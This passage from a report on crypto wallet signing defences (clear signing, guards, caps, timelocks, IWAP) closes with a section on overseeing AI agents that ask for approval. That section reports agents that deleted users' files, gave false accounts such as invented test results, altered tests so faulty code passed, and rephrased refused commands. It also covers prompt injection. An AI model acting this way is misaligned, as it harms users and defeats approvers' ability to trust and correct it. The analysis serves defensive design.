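A descriptor can also mark a field as containing another instruction, which the wallet then decodes with a second descriptor. Collins demonstrates this on a computer with a Safe transaction that deposits one USDC in Aave. The output identifies a multisig operation, an ordinary call and a deposit, which is much easier to read than several hundred hexadecimal characters, but it still gives the amount as 1000000 rather than 1 USDC. ERC-7730 also warns that nested decoding will be restricted at first, especially on hardware wallets, so multisig signers, who depend on it most,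 may have to wait longest for it.

Clear signing would probably have helped against a payload like the one Bybit's executives signed. The attackers had written the target contract, so it would have had no accurate descriptor. A wallet that followed the standard could have shown a delegatecall to an unknown contract instead of the payment the signers expected. That warning would be less effective if legitimate transactions often produced the same message.

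### Adoption in 2026

Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023. On 12 May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, became the neutral steward of the descriptor registry. Bruikman (2026) announced the change in *Clear Signing* and credited contributors including the wallet makers MetaMask, Trezor and Keycard. By November, version 2.1 of the format was current and a third version was in draft.

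Some companies have started to require clear signing. Ledger's *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts* states that the company will reject an app in its "Earn" category if even one contract call lacks it. WalletConnect, which connects wallets to applications, said that the foundation had removed every structural barrier to adoption.

Collins, whose company helped build the system, was more cautious on launch day. Contracts without a descriptor still appear as hexadecimal or as decoded function names. Air-gapped wallets, which never connect to another device, have no easy way to download a large registry that changes often, and in May the method for delivering it to them did not yet work. Clear Signing's *Implement ERC-7730* adds that some hardware wallets may not support the format's newer features. Neither Bruikman nor Collins gives the share of transactions that have a descriptor, so it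 is unclear from the launch how often signers now see a readable description.

### Who checks the descriptor

Anyone can submit a descriptor to the registry. Software checks its format and whether it fits the contract, maintainers review the wording, and outside auditors can publish their approval. But the project warns on its website that the registry "can contain low-quality or malicious entries by design". Each wallet company decides which reviewers to trust, and Clear Signing's *Governance* rules out a single policy for all of them. This keeps any one organisation from controlling every description, but signers depend on a policy they may never have seen.

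Automated checks can't establish that a description is honest. *ERC-8176*, the draft standard for auditors' approvals, points out that a descriptor could hide the amount of a spending approval and still be technically valid. Under the draft, an auditor signs a hash of the descriptor. The signature proves who signed the descriptor and that it hasn't changed since, but the auditor may have missed the hidden amount.

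An approved descriptor can also become false. If developers upgrade the contract behind an address, a function may do something new while the wallet shows the old text. People discussing the draft have proposed that descriptors identify the stored data their accuracy depends on, so that a wallet can check that data before displaying anything. They have not settled how wallets should detect withdrawn approvals or treat a developer's approval of their own descriptor.

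Some of the displayed text comes from outside the descriptor. For example, a token contract supplies its own short name, so a worthless token can use the name of a valuable one. ERC-7730 therefore requires wallets to warn about names they can't verify, and recommends showing the full address as well.

*ERC-8283*, a proposal for an on-chain registry, warns that if wallets start blocking blind signing, the current registry could become a list of permitted contracts. That would be a serious obstacle for developers of new applications, but an advantage for an exchange's cold wallet, which needs to deal with only a few contracts.

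### Simulating the transaction

A simulator runs a proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records what happens, so it does not rely on anyone's description of what a function is for. *DeepTx* (2025) describes a system that uses either a local program or a remote service to collect the internal calls, asset movements and changes to stored data. If a function named "transfer" replaced a wallet's controlling program, the simulation would show a change to the wallet's storage.

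But the simulator has to receive the same payload as the signing device. Radiant's developers simulated the genuine transaction while their hardware wallets received a different one. Moving the simulator onto the hardware wallet would solve this, but the device would then need software to run contracts and a reliable copy of the blockchain's data. In the discussion of *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, its author objects that these additions would give attackers more to exploit, and prefers a simple device that stays offline.

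Even a correct simulation only predicts what a transaction will do. In the notation used for the Drift theft, it calculates *E*(*P*, *s*<sub>0</sub>), while the network later produces *E*(*P*, *s*<sub>t</sub>). *WalletProbe* (2025) examined ten browser wallets and security extensions with simulators, including MetaMask and Coinbase's wallet. In all ten, the real result could differ from the simulated one if another transaction ran first in the same block and changed the relevant data, because the simulators tested one transaction at a time.

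A limit inside the payload gives better protection against such changes. If a swap specifies a minimum of 800 USDC, the contract enforces that minimum when the transaction runs, and the swap fails if the price has moved so far that it would return less.

### Recomputing the hash on another machine

A signer can also check the exact bytes without relying on the page that proposed them. Collins (2025) published instructions for this, *How To Verify Safe Multi-Sig Wallet Signatures*, in response to the Radiant theft and three weeks before the Bybit theft. The signer gives a program the details of the intended transaction, and the program calculates the hash that the hardware wallet should display. If the wallet displays a different hash, the signer refuses to sign.

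The value of the check depends on where the details come from. The program can download them from Safe's service, but if attackers have put a hostile transaction there, the two hashes will match, and the signer will have to spot the fraud in the decoded details. Collins therefore also describes an offline mode, in which the signer enters everything by hand. If the signer uses a separate computer and confirms the details some other way, the check shares no device, software or data source with the description it tests.

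Trail of Bits recommends comparing the two hashes byte by byte. A hash has 64 hexadecimal characters, each worth four bits. If a signer compares only eight characters, or 32 bits, an attacker can expect to find a hostile payload that matches them after about 2<sup>32</sup> (4.3 billion) attempts, which a modern computer can manage. Matching all 64 would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, more than any computer could make.

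ERC-8213 would make the comparison easier by having every wallet display the same hashes under the same names. One of them, the calldata digest, covers only the data field, so the signer must check the contract's address and the amount of ether separately. Another, the EIP-712 digest, covers all the fields of a Safe transaction. According to Collins, the Keycard Shell was the first device to adopt the standard, and it shows the calldata digest beside the decoded function.

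One critic of ERC-8213 argued that a hash would not help much, because people can't give informed consent to something they can't read. Its proposer replied that readable text has problems too, since a signer still has to compare long addresses by eye, and that the standard is meant for technically trained people. A hash comparison suits an exchange with a written procedure and a second employee to follow it, but it's a poor fit for someone buying a digital collectible on a phone. ERC-8213 also acknowledges that signers who stop trusting a website will instead trust the tool that calculates the hash.

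### Descriptions enforced by the contract

None of these defences changes the basic weakness that the signature covers the payload *P* and not the description *D*. The Ethereum Research proposal would include both. Each application's contract would contain a function *f* that produces the one correct description of any payload. The web page sends *P* and *D* to the hardware wallet, which displays *D* and signs the pair:

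σ = Sign(*k*, *H*(*P*, *D*)).

The page then submits *P* and σ to the network, leaving out *D* to save space. The contract calculates *f*(*P*) itself and checks the signature against *H*(*P*, *f*(*P*)). A corrupted page can still show a false description, but if the signer read anything other than *f*(*P*) on the device, the check fails and the contract refuses the transaction.

The contract has to do this extra work for every transaction, which may cost too much on Ethereum's main network. The proposal's author considers the method better suited to cheaper networks built on Ethereum. Users might also have to sign twice, once for the application and once to submit the transaction. Developers would have to build the function into each contract, whereas a descriptor works with existing contracts.

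In the thread *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a critic asked what would happen if hackers deployed a malicious contract with the same description as a legitimate one. The critic later argued that a true description would make people more willing to trust a contract whose code also did something else. Another participant replied that users must already trust any contract they give money to. A contract can change only its own stored data, and it can't act for users elsewhere unless they have allowed it to. On this view, the proposal protects people who use a trustworthy contract through a corrupted page, but was never meant to help those who choose the wrong contract.

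The reply is sound for ordinary calls but not for a delegatecall like the one at Bybit, which made a trusted contract run the attackers' code. To stop that theft, Safe's function *f* would itself have had to describe the delegatecall and identify its target as unknown. If *f* had instead used a description supplied by the target contract, the attackers would have written that description. The proposal's author believes the proposal would have prevented the theft, but it could have done so only if *f* had been written carefully.

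Complex transactions are difficult for any such scheme. One participant compared long descriptions to terms of service, which people accept without reading, but later said the objection was weaker than it had first seemed. Another pointed out that a full description must also cover every contract that the first contract calls. When that is impossible, the wallet has to reject the transaction or label part of it unknown, which would happen often with large applications.

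A later draft, *ERC: Onchain Clear Signing*, would have wallets display each nested call separately, using instructions embedded in the contract being called. This design needs no registry and works on air-gapped devices, but a hostile contract would again supply its own description.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

European law has a similar rule for bank payments, known as dynamic linking. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), it applies to remote electronic payments. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires the payment company to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, so a code for a €50 payment to a shop cannot authorise a €5,000 payment to a thief.

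A cryptocurrency signature already exceeds the second requirement, because it is tied to every byte of the payload. The thefts exploited the lack of anything like the first requirement. Banks can meet that one more easily, since a single payment has one amount and one payee, while an Ethereum payload may change who controls a wallet.

Banks face a similar difficulty with batch payments. The authentication code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and to all the payees, and according to a question submitted to the EBA, one file might contain thousands of account numbers. Software can tie a code to all of them, but a payer is no more likely to read them than to read 54 fields on a hardware wallet.

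### How much do clearer descriptions help?

Qin and Duan tested whether people make better decisions when a wallet explains what they are signing. They began with the survey of 50 people described earlier, three-quarters of whom had used wallets for more than a year. Respondents found function names the hardest part of a request to understand, yet the name is often the only clue a wallet gives about what a payload does.

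Next, 30 people looked at eight simulated requests and rated the risk of each from 1 to 5.

| Request | Would sign | Average risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in an organisation | 70.0% | 2.00 |
| Create a digital collectible | 60.0% | 2.87 |
| Log in to a marketplace | 46.7% | 3.27 |
| Ordinary spending approval | 43.3% | 2.93 |
| Suspicious contract | 43.3% | 2.90 |
| Unlimited spending approval | 40.0% | 4.33 |
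| Phishing request | 40.0% | 3.10 |
| Transfer over a bridge | 23.3% | 3.38 |

Participants were bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Twelve would have signed the phishing request and 14 the genuine login, though they rated the login as slightly riskier. They recognised the unlimited approval as dangerous, yet 12 would still have signed it. Across the tasks, people were less likely to sign when they saw more risk (a correlation of −0.62), so the main problem was that they often misjudged which requests were risky.

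For the main experiment, Qin and Duan recruited 128 people online who had signed transactions before and randomly assigned them to one of two simulated wallets. One copied MetaMask's normal screen, and the other added a plain-language summary, highlighted the important fields and gave a coloured risk label. Each person saw six requests and decided whether to sign each one.

| Request | Actual risk | Signed with normal screen | Signed with explanation |
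|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Bridge transfer or swap | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited spending approval | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Overall accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. Participants also reported less mental demand, which fell from 67.8 to 42.6 on a standard workload questionnaire, and less frustration, which fell from 61.2 to 38.7. However, the explanations also led far fewer people to sign the bridge transfer, a legitimate request with moderate risk, and several said they wanted to know why the wallet had given a request a medium rating.

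The paper contains some inconsistencies. Average completion times are 46.8 seconds with the normal screen and 53.6 with the explanation in the text, but 52.5 and 53.5 in the table. The second fall in false approvals is for a voting request in the text, but for phishing in the table. The percentages above fit groups of 52 and 51 people rather than two groups of 64, which matches the total of 103 in one of the statistical tests.

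These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but the improvement is large. On the four requests with a clear right answer, average accuracy calculated from the table was 62.5% with the normal screen and 87.8% with the explanation.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from the explanation and how much from the label. Participants mentioned the risk labels more than anything else, and one called them "the first thing I look at". Someone could reject a request marked red without understanding it. ERC-7730 descriptors translate a payload but do not rate its risk, so the result may overstate what the descriptors would achieve alone.

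These conditions also differ greatly from those of signing for an exchange's cold wallet. Participants risked no money, faced no time pressure and knew that the screens were simulated. They were mostly English-speaking retail users, each deciding alone. Professional signers might be more careful, or they might be less careful after years of harmless transfers.

Finally, every explanation in the experiment came from an honest decoder. One participant remarked that a mistaken explanation "would be worse than no explanation", and the results allow a rough estimate of when that would be true. Let *a* be the share of phishing attempts in which the attacker controls the decoder. Suppose that people then sign 86.3% of the time, as they did when the decoder correctly marked the login as low risk. The decoder reduces false approvals as long as

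(1 − *a*) × 17.7% + *a* × 86.3% < 32.7%,

which holds when *a* is below about 22%. Most people who encounter phishing are well under that limit, because the typical scammer controls a fake website and not the victim's wallet. An exchange may be over it. Bybit's attackers took more than two weeks to gain control of the page that described its transactions, and they would have had the same reason to go after a decoder running on that page. A decoder on the hardware wallet or on a separate computer would have been much harder for them to reach.

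## Limits that hold when the approver is deceived

A readable description is no protection once attackers control it. Other controls still work when every signer believes a false description, because they test the payload itself. Suppose a wallet has a rule *G*, which equals 1 for a permitted payload and 0 for any other. The wallet executes a payload *P* only if

the signatures are valid and *G*(*P*) = 1.

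The description *D* does not appear in this condition. If attackers can get signatures on anything they like, the most they can take with one payload is

max *L*(*P*), over every *P* with *G*(*P*) = 1,

where *L* is the loss from running the payload. Without a rule, that maximum is everything in the wallet. A good rule makes it small without stopping the owner's ordinary business.

### Wallets that refuse some actions

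A Safe wallet can enforce such a rule through a guard, a separate contract that checks each transaction after the owners have signed and can block it. Safe's *Smart Account Guard Tutorial* shows developers how to build one that blocks every delegatecall. With that guard, Bybit's wallet would have rejected the payload its executives signed. It would also have rejected the company's genuine mETH transfer of 14 January, but Bybit could have sent those tokens with an ordinary call. A ban would have disrupted WazirX even less, since the theft was its wallet's only successful delegatecall.

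Some owners do need delegatecall, for instance to bundle payments. Safe Foundation's *Guardrail* (2025) describes a guard that permits it only for contracts on a list. Owners choose the first entries when they install the guard. Later additions take effect after a delay, such as 24 hours, during which the owners can cancel them. Removals take effect immediately. Trail of Bits suggests another option, making a signature valid only for a delegatecall to one specific contract.

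A ban on delegatecall still leaves attackers other ways to steal. The Bybit attackers could have substituted an ordinary payment of the exchange's entire ether balance to themselves, although a hardware wallet that listed the amount would have made this easier to spot. In a Safe wallet, an ordinary call can also replace the owners. The narrower wallet that Rivas and colleagues recommend, which can only send ether and tokens, would prevent a change of owners but not a payment to a thief.

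A network can also check what a transaction would do. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a system in which developers register rules that transactions must not break. The computer that orders the network's transactions simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule. Linea, a network built on Ethereum, adopted the system in January 2026. A rule that a wallet's controlling program must not change would cover the Bybit theft, whatever the attackers named their function. Users then depend on the company that runs the ordering computer to apply the rules.

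### Allowed recipients and spending caps

Bybit's cold wallet mostly sent ether to one hot wallet, so a list of allowed recipients could have been very short. Safe Foundation's *Fiducia* (2025) describes a guard that holds such a list. Each entry combines a contract's address, a function and the type of call. Owners can also set a maximum for each token and recipient, such as 1,000 USDC to a business partner. By default, the guard blocks everything else.

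Liminal's list of approved addresses failed at WazirX because, by Liminal's account, it checked details the attackers had supplied. A guard on the blockchain receives the payload that is about to run, so attackers can't substitute a different one for it to check.

Spending caps limit how much a successful theft can take. The Ronin bridge, which had lost about $620 million in 2022, had such a cap when an upgrade went wrong in August 2024. The upgrade left the minimum validator approval at zero, so any signature could authorise a withdrawal, according to the security firm Three Sigma. White hats, hackers who look for flaws to report them, withdrew about 4,000 ETH and 2 million USDC, the most the bridge allowed in single transactions. They returned the funds, worth about $12 million. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that the bridge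 held more than $850 million and that its operators paused it about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal.

Ronin credited the cap with preventing further damage. But if the cap applied only to single transactions, a hostile attacker could have repeated them. About 72 rounds of that size would have emptied the bridge, which at one round per 12-second Ethereum block takes less than 15 minutes. A cap on each period of time is stronger. If the cap is *B* per period of length *T*, and the owners stop the theft after time *t*, the loss is at most

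*B* × (⌈*t*/*T*⌉ + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra 1 covers a theft that begins just before a new period. With a cap of 15,000 ETH a week, a figure chosen for illustration, Bybit could have made its usual transfers and lost at most 30,000 ETH in a short attack, about 7% of what the thieves took.

That calculation assumes the wallet can only make payments. The payload Bybit's executives signed had a value and a token amount of 0, so it would have passed any cap, and the attackers' program would then have bypassed the cap. Drift had withdrawal limits, but the attackers raised them once they had administrative control. A cap therefore needs a second rule that stops the same approvers from changing the cap or who controls the wallet.

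### Timelocks and monitoring

Drift's council had no timelock to delay its decisions, and BlockSec argues that one would have let Drift identify and block the transfer of control.

A timelock's delay has to be longer than the time people need to notice the problem and respond. Elem and Talmon examined 52 incidents in which people used emergency powers, such as pausing a service. After the first credible alert, holders of a fixed set of keys took a median of about 30 minutes to contain the incident, and councils took 60 to 90 minutes. Votes by a wider community took days or weeks. A one-hour timelock would be too short for many councils even if an alarm sounded immediately, while 24 hours would leave them most of a day to notice.

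Noticing an attack is harder than these figures suggest, because they start only once an alert has been raised. Drift stopped its service almost two and a half hours after the takeover, by which time hundreds of millions of dollars had visibly gone. A pending change of administrator moves no money, so the council would have needed software to watch for such proposals and alert someone who had not approved this one and had the power to cancel it.

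The monitoring software must not rely on the page that deceived the signers. Rivas and colleagues point out that anyone can read the signatures that Safe's server collects. If they are right that the server stored Bybit's intended transfer beside a signature for a different transaction, a program that checked each signature on arrival could have raised the alarm before the third executive signed.

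### Co-signers that apply their own rules

A policy co-signer is a program with its own key that approves a transaction only if it meets certain rules. Fiducia can include one for transactions that are not on the owners' list. The program might simulate the payload, compare it with known attacks or refer large amounts to a person. If it signs, the transaction runs at once. If it refuses or is offline, the owners must add the transaction type to the list and wait out the delay. Attackers who had deceived the owners but not the co-signer would need the owners to sign two hostile payloads, and the owners would have until the delay ended to notice the first one.

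Liminal was in effect WazirX's co-signer, but even if it had refused the payload, the attackers could have tried to deceive a fourth WazirX employee. A guard that requires the co-signer's approval, however many owners have signed, would have stopped this from working.

A compulsory co-signer gives the company that runs it power over other people's money. Safe Foundation avoided this in a consumer app it built and later shelved. The wallet needed two of three signatures, and the user could always override the Foundation's co-signer with the other two. This protects users if the Foundation disappears or refuses an honest payment, but a user who believes a false description can override a correct refusal. The design therefore included a delay for the largest transfers.

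### What the limits might have changed

The judgements below are counterfactual. Attackers who faced these limits would have adapted their plans, and outsiders do not know all the controls the exchanges already had. Trail of Bits, which recommended several such limits for Bybit, acknowledges that it was partly guessing about the company's setup.

| Theft | Limit | Probable effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
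| Bybit, 2025 | Payments to the hot wallet only | Blocks the payload | Attackers could go after the hot wallet next |
| WazirX, 2024 | No delegatecall | Blocks the payload | An ordinary payment to the attackers would still pass |
| Radiant, 2024 | One-day delay before a lending pool's program changes | Gives the other eight signers time to cancel | The attackers may have infected more signers' computers |
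| DMM, 2024 | Fixed recipients, checked when signing | Blocks a payment to a new address | Public accounts do not describe DMM's existing checks |
| Drift, 2026 | One-day delay before the administrator changes | Gives the rest of the council time to cancel | Someone has to notice the proposal |
| Binance, 2026 | No outside program may control a wallet | Prevents about $3.35 billion of the loss | Ordinary transfers continue unless a cap stops them |
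| Bitget, 2026 | Daily cap enforced by the signing machines | Reduces the loss | The attackers might have been able to raise the cap |
| Ronin, 2022 | Daily cap on withdrawals | Reduces the loss | Nobody noticed for six days, so up to seven days' worth could leave |

The Radiant theft provides the best evidence about timing. Elem and Talmon report that Radiant's council stopped the theft on every affected blockchain within two hours of its start, so a one-day delay would probably have given the council enough time to prevent it if someone had spotted the pending change.

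### Binding a withdrawal to the customer's instruction

A hot wallet is harder to restrict, because it must pay thousands of strangers quickly. Syed and colleagues designed the Intent-Bound Withdrawal Authorization Protocol (IWAP) for an exchange whose withdrawal software is already under an attacker's control. That software, the backend, can propose transactions but can't create the instructions that justify them. A withdrawal goes through six steps:

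1. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, asset and network. A separate service, the intent authority, signs a record of these details and sends it directly to the machines that enforce the rules.
2. The backend proposes a payload. An enforcing machine decodes it and compares every effect with the record. If anything differs or the machine can't interpret part of it, the withdrawal stops.
3. The machine obtains fresh evidence that approved software is running.
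4. It asks another service to reserve part of a spending budget. In one indivisible operation, this service marks the customer's instruction as used, records the payload's hash and charges the budget.
5. Each signing machine decodes the payload for itself, checks it against the reservation and signs.
6. The backend sends the signed transaction to the network.

The second step covers the property that Binance's signing service apparently lacked. It also prevents ordinary withdrawal credentials from approving changes of control, such as a new owner, a module, an upgrade or an EIP-7702 authorisation, even when the payload moves no money. Those changes need separate approval from people who do not handle withdrawals.

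The budget in the fourth step follows a simple rule. If *U* is the amount already reserved in the current period, *x* the new request including its maximum fee, and *B* the budget, the service admits the request only if

*U* + *x* ≤ *B*.

Suppose *B* is $100 million and *U* is $70 million. A request for $25 million passes and raises *U* to $95 million. Another for $10 million would bring the total to $105 million, so the service holds it. If two $25 million requests had instead arrived together when *U* was $70 million, and the service had checked both before recording either, both could have passed, bringing the total to $120 million. Checking and recording each request in one operation prevents this.

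The charge remains even if the transaction does not appear on the blockchain. At WazirX, the attackers kept signatures from failed transactions and used them later, so a missing transaction doesn't prove that its signature is harmless. All the blockchains must also share one budget. The Binance thieves took money on roughly ten blockchains, by Donnelly's count, so a separate $100 million limit on each would have let them take about $1 billion.

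These protections depend on independent machines. Every group that can produce a signature must include at least one machine that applies the checks correctly, so a 3-of-5 arrangement is protected only if attackers control at most two machines. The customer must also see a true description in the first step. Attackers who falsified that screen could still steal from the customer, but no more than that customer's balance and the remaining budget allow.

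### How the protocol was tested

Syed and colleagues wrote a simplified version in Python and tested it on synthetic data. They generated 1,200 invalid requests, 100 for each of twelve faults, including a changed recipient, a disguised transfer of control and a repeated instruction. The program rejected all of them and accepted all 3,000 valid requests. The median check took 0.234 milliseconds, not counting signing or network traffic.

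The budget was tested with 64 simultaneous requests, each for 20 units including the fee, against a limit of 100. In each of 20 trials, the program admitted exactly five requests. Seven of the checks were also removed one at a time, and each removal let through a request designed to exploit the missing check.

In another test, the attacker held the intent authority's key and could invent customer instructions. The program accepted these malicious requests until the budget ran out. Each request was for 9 units, plus 1 reserved for the fee, so with a budget of 100 units, ten requests passed and the attacker got 90. With budgets of 250 and 500, the attacker got 225 and 450. This resembles the Bitget theft, where attackers forged withdrawal commands, and it is the best argument for keeping the budget separate from the record of instructions.

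The results show that the program follows its own rules. They are weaker evidence that the rules would stop a real attacker, because the same researchers chose both the rules and the faults. The program also compared fields that were already labeled. A real exchange would have to work out those fields from raw transactions on many blockchains, and a clever payload might mislead it at that step. The test had no real customers, signing hardware or blockchain. Syed and colleagues do not claim that their protocol would have prevented the Binance theft.

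### Delay, blocked payments and emergencies

The cryptocurrency industry has tried for years to remove the "intermediaries, delays and controls" of traditional finance, according to Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto's Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026). Restoring some of them is least disruptive for cold wallets. Bybit could have allowed for a day's delay by starting its routine top-ups a day earlier, while a customer waiting for a withdrawal would find the same delay much more annoying.

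Strict checks also stop legitimate payments. When Syed and colleagues gave 1% of valid requests outdated evidence about the software, the program held exactly those requests. At that rate, the program would have held 189,000 of the 18.9 million payments sent from Binance 14. Exchanges often combine many withdrawals in one transaction, and under IWAP a single unmatched payment would hold up the whole batch. A budget can also stop legitimate payments if it runs out on a busy day.

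Even a loose cap can be useful. In Elem and Talmon's data on 601 technical attacks, fewer than 50 caused about 80% of the losses. A cap well above an exchange's busiest normal day would rarely affect customers but could prevent most of the damage from a theft as large as Binance's.

Exceptions for emergencies create another trade-off. Elem and Talmon estimate the cost of an emergency power as the permanent cost of trusting whoever holds it plus the expected cost of incidents, which depends on how quickly the holder can respond. Suppose a theft costs $2 million a minute and has a 2% chance of happening each year. A keyholder who stops it in 30 minutes saves $90 million compared with a council that takes 75, or $1.8 million a year on average. The council is still better if users value its extra safeguards at more than $1.8 million a year.

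Emergency powers can also expire too soon. When attackers exploited the trading service Balancer in November 2025, its team could pause the newer pools, but its power to pause some older ones had expired, and those pools lost money. A permanent power to pause would have helped, provided it allowed nothing else. Syed and colleagues warn against letting a pause function become a way to transfer funds. Owners who may need to move money quickly can add their own reserve wallet to the list of allowed recipients in advance.

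### Attacks on the rules

Attackers have a reason to change a wallet's rules, as they did at Drift and perhaps at WazirX. If signers can remove a guard immediately, attackers can trick them into doing so with one more false description. Safe Foundation therefore made removing Fiducia subject to the same kind of delay as adding an entry to its list.

Less obvious changes can have the same effect. Syed and colleagues note that restoring an old backup must not bring back an old policy, and that automatic refills can defeat a cap on a hot wallet. If the cap limits only the wallet's balance, and software refills the wallet whenever it runs low, thieves can keep emptying it.

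Protecting the rules too well is also dangerous, because a faulty guard can block every transaction, including the one that would remove it. Safe Foundation therefore advises owners to have a recovery plan, but a recovery procedure that bypasses the guard gives attackers another way in. Syed and colleagues recommend that exchanges first list every route that can produce a usable signature, including backups, suppliers' maintenance access and emergency procedures, because attackers could use one unrestricted route to avoid the checks on all the others.

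## What carries over to AI agents that ask for approval

Much like a signer at Bybit, someone who approves an AI agent's action reads a description and triggers a payload. How similar the two cases are depends on the agent. A coding agent writes and runs software on its user's computer, while a payment agent spends its user's money.

In a coding agent, an AI model proposes each action as text, and an ordinary program called the harness carries it out. The harness can ask the user for approval first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in auto mode, which asks them less often.

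Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. A shopping agent finds the goods and drafts a mandate, a record of what the user authorises. Separate software, the Trusted Surface, shows the mandate to the user and obtains a signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the Trusted Surface to be ordinary code with no language model in it.

| | Multisig wallet | Coding agent | Payment agent under AP2 |
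|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the description | The wallet page and the signing device | The harness, often with an explanation by the agent | The Trusted Surface, from content the agent drafted |
| Who builds the payload | The wallet page | The AI model | The agent, around an order that the merchant has signed |
| What the approver can check independently | Recipient, amount and hash, on a second computer | The command's text and the files it names, but rarely all its effects | Goods and price, through the merchant's signature |
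| When the action runs | Once there are enough signatures, possibly much later | Usually at once, and again later if the user allows repeats | At once, or later within limits the user has signed |

At Bybit, one web page both built the payload and described it, so an AI model that does both is less of a change than it seems. But a wallet page normally runs fixed code, which programmers can audit and which always describes the same transfer the same way, while a model writes a new explanation each time.

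The link between approval and payload is also weaker for AI agents. A wallet signature covers every byte of *P*, whereas a coding agent's user typically clicks a button and trusts the harness to run the command it displayed. *Approval Laundering* (2026) points out that the text in an approval prompt may not disclose the actual command.

### An exact command with unknown effects

Displaying the exact command does not solve the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py".

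This command runs setup.py, a Python program with a conventional name for an installation script. The command looks routine, and the screen displays every character correctly. But the program can do anything the user's account can, and the screen doesn't show whether it will install a library or delete the user's documents.

In the notation used for the Drift theft, the state *s* in *E*(*P*, *s*) includes the contents of setup.py. Different scripts produce different effects even when *D*, *P* and the hash of *P* are identical. The description is true but doesn't contain enough information to judge the action.

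When an agent asks for approval to run a file, the nearest equivalent in a wallet is a delegatecall to outside code. A signer could at least look up that code, which nobody can edit, but a file on a laptop can change between the approval and the run. The agent may have written the file a few minutes earlier.

A harness could display the script and tie the approval to hashes of both the command and the script. That would work for a short script that does everything itself. But many scripts call or download other programs, so the approver could have thousands of lines to read. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that an approval can name a command exactly and still omit an effect of the workflow the command starts.

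### Three origins of a wrong description

An agent's description can be wrong because the agent made a mistake, because an outsider redirected it through prompt injection, or because it is misaligned. The approver may see the same words in all three cases.

Errors are the best documented. Zhong and colleagues found that the model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, usually because its action did not match what the user wanted. Agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive. One tried to remove a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" means that directory on the command line. If the agent had explained its plan, it would have described its intention accurately but been wrong about what the command would do.

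Some agents also misreported what they had done. In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% gave false accounts, such as invented test results. These statements came after the action, not in a request for approval. But a user who has just read "No problems occurred", as one did after an agent erased a file, will judge the next request using false information.

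Prompt injection appears in 21 of the reports. Some of these are probably demonstrations, since the collection contains 49 demonstrated attacks, 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 83 weaknesses. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

The evidence for misaligned agents depends on how broadly the term is defined. Zhong and colleagues cite deployed agents that changed a test so that faulty code would pass. These may qualify if the term covers any agent that pursues an unintended aim, though the reports record what the agents did and not why. A narrower definition covers only agents that plan to win approval for a harmful action by deceiving their approver. The best-known examples of models deceiving their overseers come from staged tests, in which researchers gave a model a goal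 and a reason to hide what it was doing. Such deception by deployed agents is so far mainly a prediction.

The origin affects which second opinion is worth having:

| Origin | Evidence | What a second AI reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Many incidents with deployed agents | A fresh look at the command |
| Prompt injection | Attacks and demonstrations against deployed agents | No exposure to the material that carried the instructions |
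| Misaligned agent | Altered tests in deployed agents, which may have other causes; deliberate deception in staged tests | Different aims, which another copy of the same model may not have |

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need human approval. A model exposed to the same untrusted content as the agent must not have the final say, because that content could cause it to rate a dangerous action as low-risk.

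### What makes agents harder to oversee

A short list of permitted actions would have covered what Bybit's cold wallet was used for, but the actions a coding agent needs change with every task. In 42% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. But agents also have good reasons to go outside the project, such as reading a program's settings.

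Harness developers have written long lists of commands to allow, block or refer to the user. The list in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has 120 rules in about 4,700 lines of code. These rules apply to the text of a command, but many different commands can delete the same file. So a useful rule for shell commands has to apply to the effect, *E*(*P*, *s*), whereas a wallet's guard can apply its rule to the payload *P*.

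A user who approves a coding agent's actions one by one also faces far more requests than the signers at Bybit did, and can face hundreds in one session. Reviewing 300 requests at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had set the agent to act without asking.

Users can also grant standing authority bit by bit. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request in which Codex proposed to change one word in one file, with an option never to ask again about the same kind of editing command. A user who chose that option to save a few seconds would have approved later edits as well. AWS advises limiting such a grant to a specific command, pattern of inputs or resource, and making it revocable. Someone also has to remember to revoke it, which did not happen with Ronin's permission.

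A refusal may not settle the matter either. After a refusal, an agent can propose a different command with the same effect and explain it differently. If an approver catches each harmful request independently with probability *c*, the probability that at least one of *n* requests gets through is

1 − *c*<sup>n</sup>.

If *c* is 95%, a value chosen only for illustration, this is 51% after 14 requests. Approvers who become suspicious after the first refusal will do better, but only if they can recognise when a request repeats an earlier one.

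### What makes agents easier to oversee

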